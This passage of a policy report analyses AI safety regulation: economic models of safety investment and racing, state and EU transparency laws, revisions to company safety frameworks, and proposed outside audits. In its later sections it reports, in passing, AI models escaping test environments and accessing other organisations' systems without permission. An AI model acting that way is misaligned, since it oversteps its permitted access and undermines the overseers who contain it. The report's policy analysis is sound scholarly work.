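Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The generalist can then stop investing, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist stays in the market because its revenue of 0.245 just covers its spending of 0.240. The generalist earns more than before, and final safety falls to 0.49.

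The table gives other cases, calculated from the paper's equations with an equal split.

| Rule | Generalist's safety level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
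| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the specialist lowers final safety to that minimum, a fall of up to about a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the generalist would lose more revenue than it saved by cutting its investment.

In the paper's worked example, the companies split revenue to maximise their joint profit. The generalist then takes 88% of the revenue and invests almost as much as before (0.245), but final safety still falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always some weak rule on the specialist that lowers final safety when costs take this form and both companies get part of the revenue. The range of harmful rules is wider when the generalist's share is larger.

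The result depends on the specialist adding a fixed amount of safety when there is no rule. Because it doesn't compensate for a less safe model, the generalist loses revenue if it cuts its own safety work, and the rule removes that loss. The result also depends on the specialist having no other supplier. If a rival developer offered a model with a safety level of 0.25 on the same terms, the specialist would earn 0.188 by switching, compared with 0.005 if it stayed. Competition between frontier developers could therefore prevent much of the backfiring, although the paper doesn't model it.

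Minimum requirements for both companies raise safety and increase both companies' profits. Each company would like the other to invest more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule. A developer might therefore support regulation even if it didn't want to raise its rivals' costs.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated almost 50,000 games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Weak rules on the specialist again backfired. When it was expensive for one company to improve both performance and safety, the company the regulator targeted worked on safety and the other on performance.

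### One provider and several competing customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider and at least two competing downstream firms. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, does further safety training, and decides how much to produce. The downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice.

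Let n be the provider's investment and k each firm's, both measured in training examples, with n = 1 meaning that the provider does no extra training. The safety level of a firm's product is k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the firm's particular task. Without regulation, the investments are

each firm's investment = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

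provider's investment = max(1, min(n_s, n_b))

Here k_m is the safety level at which one more training example costs a firm as much as it saves in accidents. The provider would choose n_s if its training only replaced the firms' own, and n_b if the firms had stopped training and the provider's training made their products safer. If a regulator requires the provider to invest at least n₀, the second formula becomes max(n₀, min(n_s, n_b)).

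When firms pay a subscription, as opposed to a charge for each use,

n_s = (m × φ × ρ × λ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where m is the number of firms, φ is the provider's share of the gains from each bargain, and λ/λ_p is the cost of a firm's training example relative to the provider's.

The example is a hypothetical market with eight firms, φ and ρ both equal to one half, equal training costs of 1 per example, and k_m = 5. The provider invests (8 × ½ × ½)² = 4, which gives every firm a safety level of 2, and each firm adds 3. The last row of the table also depends on the assumption that accident costs are inversely proportional to the safety level.

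| Minimum for the provider | Provider's investment | Each firm's investment | Final safety level | Total spending on training | Change in provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 5 | 27 | 0 |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 23 | −4 |
| 36 | 36 | 0 | 6 | 35 | −17 |

The provider underinvests because it pays for all of its training but gets only half of what the firms save. The industry's total cost would be lowest if the provider invested 16. A minimum of 16 would quadruple the provider's investment without making any product safer, since the firms would cut their own training enough to offset the increase. Final safety rises only if the minimum exceeds 25. A regulator that looked only at the provider's safety budget would greatly overestimate how well the minimum of 16 had worked.

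A strict minimum can also make the provider leave the market. In the example, a provider that earned less than about 17 before the rule would leave if it had to invest 36. Strict rules on the downstream firms could make them stop using AI.

Weak rules don't backfire in this model because the firms already make up any shortfall. If the provider cuts its training, each firm still brings its product up to k_m but agrees to pay the provider less, so the provider loses money. A minimum below k_m therefore changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the revenue split before anyone invests, and the specialist makes up the shortfall only because the rule requires it. Which model is closer to reality depends partly on whether customers renegotiate what they pay when a frontier model turns out to be less safe.

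Each downstream firm invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer product takes sales from rivals. But more competitors also mean lower profits, which give each firm less reason to invest. Adding firms therefore tends to lower the final safety level when there are few firms and raise it when there are many, because the provider can then spread the cost of its training over more customers.

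The main model has only one provider, assumes perfect enforcement, and covers everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. The omission of catastrophic risks matters because the firms invest to reduce their own losses, so they would have much less reason to prevent a disaster that mostly harmed other people.

Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers, where switching is costly and each firm can threaten to change provider. The threat lowers fees, but Tsoy argues that it leaves safety investment unchanged. This seems to hold only if each provider keeps the same number of customers. If two providers shared the eight firms equally in the example above, n_s would fall from 4 to 1, so neither would do any extra training. The firms would still bring their products to 5, but at greater expense.

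Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025) study whether new providers can enter the market. In Tsoy's summary, a provider in their model can enter only if its product is safe enough compared with others. Their paper's title states that "multi-objective learning reduces barriers to market entry", so balancing safety against performance need not protect established companies. The fixed cost of a mandated test is a separate issue and could still keep small companies out.

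### Testing and liability when developers are optimistic

Instead of requiring tests, a government could make developers pay for any harm they cause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) compares the two approaches in a model with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its product to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the product or withdraw it. The developer ignores most of the harm to other people and is more optimistic than society about the risks.

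Liability works if the developer and society agree about the risks, but not if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose a release would earn the developer 100 and might cause damage of 5,000. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 4%, so the expected damage is 200, more than the release would earn. The developer puts the chance at 1%, so it expects to pay only 50 and goes ahead. Limited liability makes the problem worse. A developer with only 1,000 to lose would expect to pay 40 even if it agreed with the regulator about the risk, so it would still go ahead.

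A tax of 200 charged in advance would stop this release. But to also get the size of the test right, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, and a developer could then pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

The best policy in the model is a mandated test followed by a decision to approve or withdraw the product. The regulator limits how many people take part in the test, since it exposes them to harm and the developer would otherwise include too many. The policy works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

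This is an argument for requiring developers to pass safety tests rather than only to run them. However, the developer in the model can't spend money to make its product safer, so the model doesn't show whether the policy would raise safety investment. Test results are also public in the model, whereas a real regulator may have to rely on a developer that knows more than it reveals.

### Races between frontier developers

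Each of these models has a single frontier developer, at least in its main version. The best-known model with several developers comes from a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which having more competitors can make developers less cautious. Fudenberg and Koh describe it in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) as a static game in which firms make one final decision and may sacrifice safety to finish first.

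A simplified example shows how the number of competitors can matter. Several equally good developers compete for a prize worth 100. A developer that rushes always beats careful ones, but rushing brings a 60% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A developer that rushes while the others are careful can therefore expect 40. If there are two developers and both are careful, each can expect 50, so neither gains by rushing. With three careful developers, each can expect only about 33, so each is tempted to rush. If all three rush, each can expect only about 13.

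Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this temptation in more detail. Each of N developers chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Faster work improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all the companies. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative risk by at least

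N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. The first term grows with N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and the second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. If one rule set the same research share for every developer, the threshold would be just r, because no developer would lose its place in the race if they all slowed down together.

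| | Threshold (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Months to highly advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capabilities, so these figures are not forecasts. The calculation also assumes that an extra developer adds no danger if everyone's research share stays the same. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, having more developers may lead each one to slow down, but total risk still rose with the number of developers in the cases Gan calculated, which ranged from one developer to five.

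Gan also asks what would happen if a rule raised every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. With three developers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no computing power for customers. They can do this because the model leaves out revenue earned from customers during the race. Real companies need that revenue, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would speed up.

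The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, asks for safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan therefore concludes that the accord can lower the risk without slowing the race.

In Gan's model, developers choose one research share and keep it. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. In their model, a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances by itself at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm passes this threshold, and the risk can grow as the firm moves further beyond it.

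If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can pace themselves to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. The paper's pacing strategy requires the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate, to be at least as large as the extra profit growth from racing. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 5% a year at full speed, and safety advances at 60% of that speed. Pacing would cut that growth by two percentage points, so the risk would have to be at least 2% a year. At intermediate risk, a rule might only have to move the firms from racing to pacing, since their own interests could then keep them there.

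Two other results are relevant to mandated tests. First, faster progress in safety makes pacing easier. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers responded to more productive safety research by racing faster, which lost 26–34% of the benefit. Second, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because one firm can build a lead before the other responds. Testing models that a company uses only internally could therefore help, if its rivals learned the results soon enough.

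Neither paper models how much developers choose to spend on safety. The papers show why competition may make developers hurry, but not whether a mandate would make them invest more than it required.

### When rivals help

In Puller's model, a second producer makes firms more willing to innovate, while in the racing models, extra competitors are dangerous. These results are compatible because Puller's firms gain by meeting a safety standard more cheaply than their rivals, whereas firms racing without a standard gain by being first, and caution slows them down.

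A binding rule is also more valuable when there are more developers. In Gan's calculations, the common limit on research would cut the chance of catastrophe by 47 percentage points with two developers, 69 with three and 75 with four. These figures don't account for enforcement, which would be harder with more developers.

Requiring developers to pass a safety test could lead them to compete partly on safety. Suppose three developers have equally capable models but may not release them until they pass. With Gan's value for κ, a developer that passed three months before the other two would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 39%, so it would have a commercial reason to invest in passing sooner. A rule that required developers to take the test but not to pass it would give them no such advantage.

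Mandated safety tests spur investment only if the regulator is willing to keep an important developer's model off the market and gaming the test is harder than making the model safer.

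## Rules that make AI developers publish their safety tests

The economic models suggest that a developer has more reason to invest if it must pass a safety test than if it must only report the result. California and New York have chosen the weaker requirement. Large developers must write, publish and follow their own safety rules, but they may release a model whatever its tests show unless those rules forbid it. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can recall a model.

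### What the laws require

All three sets of rules centre on a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous and what it will do if it is. The table draws mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and European rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The thresholds refer to the number of calculations a company uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

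| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOPs with annual revenue of at least $500 million | The same, if the model is developed or used in New York | Providers of models of at least 10^25 FLOPs, and of smaller ones that officials designate |
| Main duties | Publish a framework and safety information on new models, and report serious incidents | Much the same | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents and protect models from theft |
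| Who sets the standard | The developer | The developer, though a state agency can add rules | The developer, within a Code of Practice or by another method the Commission accepts |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

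California's *SB 53* requires each large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills at least 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It followed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Before passing SB 53, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a legislative committee analysis. They also let developers send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they use only internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

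New York's law was originally stronger. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that developers could not release a model if their own tests found an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version closely follows SB 53, which contains no such ban. Unlike SB 53, it lets New York's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

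The AI Act states developers' duties broadly, and the Code of Practice fills in the details. Developers who follow the Code must review their framework at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The Code covers more risks than the American laws do, including large-scale manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

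The maximum fines differ greatly. California's is $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company that has to publish a framework there could easily afford that, since it earns about $500 million a year, or more than $1 million a day. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Hochul's office. The EU's is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

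### How thresholds decide who has to comply

According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. It estimated that about fifteen more used between 10^25 and 10^26. On those estimates, the American laws would apply to two companies.

The true number is almost certainly higher, because several leading developers don't disclose how much computing power they use. Anthropic has no model on Epoch's list of three, yet it has published a compliance framework that closely follows SB 53's wording, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the computing power developers report.

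A fixed computing threshold also covers more companies over time. The same paper reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used 10^25 FLOPs would reach 10^26 in about 20 months. The revenue threshold limits how many more companies are covered. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that both states use it to limit their laws to large developers, so a start-up with $100 million in revenue would not have to publish a framework even if its model were the most powerful in the world.

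Computing power is also a rough guide to danger. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that computing thresholds could catch harmless models and miss risky smaller ones. Newsom gave a similar reason for his 2024 veto. The AI Office can deal with the second problem by designating a smaller model as risky. California considered and dropped a slower version of this power that would have required the legislature's approval each time.

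### Who signed the EU Code

The Code is voluntary, so developers' responses show who found its terms acceptable. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) reported 26 early signatories. By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

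| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright chapter an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation. Google signed despite worrying that the Code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe.

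Companies that refuse to sign the code must still obey the Act, but have to prove it in some other way. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits give even a company that plans no extra safety work good reasons to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of investment.

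### What developers promise when they write the standard

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%.

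Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on specifying how often they would test their models. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The scores measure written promises, so a company may do more or less than its framework says. The scores also don't predict which companies signed the EU Code. xAI had the lowest score on measures to reduce risk, 5%, but signed the Code's safety chapter, while Meta scored 20% and didn't sign any part of the Code.

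One advantage of letting the developer write the standard is that, as Bores argues, companies know their own best practices better than regulators do. Regulators also don't have to predict what each company can achieve, a difficulty American officials faced with carmakers in 1973.

But if the penalty applies to broken promises, a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. Suppose a developer plans to run ten tests on each model. If it promises all ten in its framework and skips one to launch on time, it could be fined, but if it promises only "appropriate" tests, skipping one probably breaks no promise. So the law may discourage precise promises even from a developer that intends to run all ten. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, and note that it remains legally unclear what would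 count as a violation under SB 53.

Rules that companies write for themselves also do little about competitive pressure. Bores describes a company that spends six months on safety testing while its competitor spends three and launches first. The slower company loses customers, so it cuts its testing to three months. A common minimum of six months would solve this problem, but a duty to publish would not, because the faster company could publish a three-month plan and follow it fully.

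Some frameworks have a version of the laggard problem, though their developers, unlike the carmakers of the 1970s, could relax the standard themselves. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks, both Anthropic's and OpenAI's allowed the company to judge its safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without them.

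Publishing could still encourage investment if customers, investors or future employees rewarded the safer company. The evidence for this is not strong so far. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The index attributes this to companies wanting to avoid a low score but having little reason to stand out. If that is right, publication may lead the worst companies to improve without giving the best ones much reason to do so.

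A regulator could compare companies' promises, much as Japan's officials compared refrigerators, and make the best promise on each criterion the minimum for everyone. The 54% score suggests that this would roughly triple what the median company promises, while requiring only what at least one developer had already accepted. But the ratchet effect would then give each company a reason to promise less.

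### What changed in the published documents

Several developers expanded their frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions new sections on harmful manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and models that copy themselves.

Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the companies. Zhu classified each material change as a weakening, a strengthening or an addition, counting removals and moves to another document as weakenings. Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn from the company's own account of the revision that the specific commitment had changed, and in which direction. The figures in the table come from this study.

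| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Changes not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six before 2026 | 113 | 32 | 52 | 60% |
| All six in 2026 | 117 | 45 | 121 | 67% |
| Anthropic | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

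The percentages for the two groups leave out xAI, which never published an account of its changes.

Zhu's main finding is that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. If new commitments also count as changes, weakenings made up 57% of all changes before 2026 and 41% in 2026. Most of that drop comes from Meta, which added 57 commitments in one revision. Without Meta, the 2026 share is 52%.

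These counts weight all commitments equally, even though some are more important than others. Making one commitment vaguer or optional could matter more than adding ten paragraphs on governance. Google DeepMind's definition of a dangerous level of research ability once included an example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments, but later made this optional.

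SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a list of every changed commitment, and companies failed to identify fully 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu recommends that the law require a complete list. Anthropic has published marked-up versions of five of its seven revisions, but not of its largest, which loosened several commitments that had applied regardless of what competitors did.

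That revision also moved Anthropic's commitments on security audits into its compliance framework. A developer may find it convenient to keep its legal promises in a short document and its broader ambitions in another that it can change more freely. This would limit its legal risk, but the law would then cover less of its safety work.

The study can't show that the laws caused any of these changes, because it covers only six revisions on each side of the date and the models also changed a great deal. AI models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and only Zhu reviewed the results by hand. The checks agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, but less well on whether the company had announced the change, so the first finding is more reliable.

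Other measures don't show a clear improvement either. The average score on the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, after the EU's duties had begun but before SB 53 took effect. The 2025 edition added new questions and new companies, which probably explains part of the fall.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe their training data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI and Google published brief, general statements, Anthropic gave the most detail, and xAI challenged the law in court. Requiring developers to publish information evidently doesn't make their disclosures comparable unless the law specifies what they must contain.

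### What testing costs

Opponents of testing laws often argue that the cost will slow innovation. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a good set of tests before release would cost about $235,000. That is 0.3% of the estimated $78 million cost of training GPT-4 and 0.12% of the $191 million cost of Google's Gemini.

Those figures are old, and newer models that can work alone for many hours probably cost far more to test. But even at a hundred times Wilson's estimate, the tests would add only 2.4% to a training budget of $1 billion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also predicts that compliance will be a small part of development costs, since only a few companies can train frontier models and each does so once or twice a year.

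*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much higher relative costs for complying with the EU's AI Act: up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs. These estimates cover AI systems more generally, and the two figures are equal for a project that costs about €2.4 million. The disagreement is therefore largely about company size. The table applies Wilson's figure to different budgets.

| Training budget | Cost of tests as a share |
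|---|---|
| $2 million | 12% |
| $20 million | 1.2% |
| $191 million | 0.12% |
| $1 billion | 0.02% |

A mandated test could clearly deter a small entrant, but a company with a $2 million budget is far below the California and New York thresholds. Deterrence is a bigger concern in the EU, which has no revenue threshold and could impose its heavier duties on a fairly small company with a large model. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* warns of costs in the billions of dollars, but that figure covers AI laws across the whole economy, and AEI calls such estimates notoriously unreliable.

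Delaying a release would cost developers more than the tests. If a new model would earn $20 million a month, a developer that waited three months for test results would lose $60 million in revenue, about 255 times Wilson's estimate. SB 53 sets no minimum testing period, which is one reason it costs developers so little.

A trivial cost also means the mandate itself adds little investment. A developer that spends an extra 0.1% of its training budget on tests has barely changed its priorities. Any larger effect depends on what the developer does with the results, which SB 53 mostly lets it decide.

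### California's next decisions

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this arrangement as a first step. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in the wrong methods, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandated transparency the right place to start.

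The rules for checking compliance are less developed than the rules for publishing. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Ziosi and colleagues agree that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents.

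They also identify several choices that California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework must be. The level of detail matters most for investment. If the state accepted a promise of "appropriate" testing, a developer could comply without changing anything. If it required each framework to specify the tests, their frequency and the result that would stop a release, a vague promise would no longer be enough to comply.

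In November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments, Governor Newsom's administration recommended that California set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns among the proposals.

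## Outside testing of frontier AI models

An outside auditor checks a developer's tests or safeguards and is independent of that developer. It could be a private company, a charity, a government laboratory or a competitor. California's government wants to add independent testing to its law, and the federal government has persuaded six companies to accept a form of it voluntarily.

### The White House accord

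On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. (Some lists name xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.) Several of the companies had recently disclosed that models had got out of their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had disclosed four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

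The accord has four layers. It originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them out of systems they should not enter | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
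| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers | The companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

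The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, which is awkward. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as calling these "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. An auditor can then confirm that a company follows its standards without showing that the standards are good. A company that already has a safety team may also be able to comply without spending much more.

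The accord may still matter as a first step. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. It also followed a June 2026 executive order, described in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI 17 months earlier.

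### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had made three main proposals to require outside testing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
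| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who sets the standard | No binding federal safety standard | The regulator, in deciding what to approve | The government |
| Who can block a release | The government | The government, since every advanced model needs approval | The Commerce Secretary |

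MONITOR and SAFE would both require developers to pass, which gives them a clear commercial reason to fix faults. Under FRONTIER, that reason depends on whether developers expect the government to use its power to block a release. Suppose a blocked release would cost a developer $1 billion, and extra safety work would reduce the chance of a block from 5% to 1%. The work is then worth up to $40 million to the developer. If the developer thinks the government would never block an important model, as the judges thought about the big carmakers in 1973, the work has no value as a way to avoid a block.

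SAFE goes furthest of the three because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. Jacobs complains that companies "write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). SAFE is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. But it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the computing power used to train frontier models would grow eightfold if it kept doubling every six months.

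FRONTIER has changed since Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it together in July, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still useful because it describes in detail how private verification could work.

1. An organisation applies for a licence and submits a plan that includes the benchmarks and methods it would use.
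2. An official in the Commerce Department decides whether the plan is adequate and whether the organisation is independent of the AI industry.
3. The licensed organisation assesses how well the largest developers manage catastrophic risks.
4. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored.

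The text defines a model as adequately safe if its developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. For example, a model with a 4% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $40 billion. It fails if its expected benefits are $30 billion and passes if they are $50 billion. The developer of the failing model could therefore pass by investing in making it either safer or more useful, and companies already have plenty of reasons to make their models more useful.

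### Would required tests create an industry?

The 1970 exhaust limits created a large market for catalyst makers, who then did much of the inventing. Required AI tests could similarly bring money to independent evaluators, but the market would have far fewer customers. Under the July text, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

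If ten developers each released four models a year, and each model needed a set of tests costing $235,000, Wilson's 2024 estimate, the whole market would be worth about $9.4 million a year. Catalytic converters for one million cars cost buyers $150 million at the price GM gave Congress in the 1970s. Each set of AI tests would have to cost about $3.75 million to match that figure, even without adjusting it for inflation. Tests of models that can work alone for days may well cost that much, so a modest industry is plausible.

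Another, more important difference from catalysts is that a converter cleaned the exhaust, whereas a safety test only measures a model's risks. A testing requirement creates demand for evaluators, and if models must also pass, it creates demand for whatever helps them do so. The closest equivalent of a catalyst maker is therefore a company that sells safeguards, such as software that detects attempts to misuse a model. Such companies would gain more from MONITOR or SAFE than from a rule that only required an audit.

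FRONTIER's July text would have created a second, somewhat larger market by requiring annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. The requirement would have applied to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, called it "a visibility bill at heart", though with a strong emergency power attached. Supporters quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, welcomed the spending thresholds because they would spare smaller companies the paperwork. But exempting more companies also makes each evaluator more dependent on its remaining customers.

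### Who pays the evaluator

The July text would have barred a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, but it would have let the developer hire and pay the auditor. It would also have required verification organisations to report their sources of funding. These rules deal better with hidden conflicts of interest than with the obvious one, that an auditor may lose a customer if it fails the customer's model.

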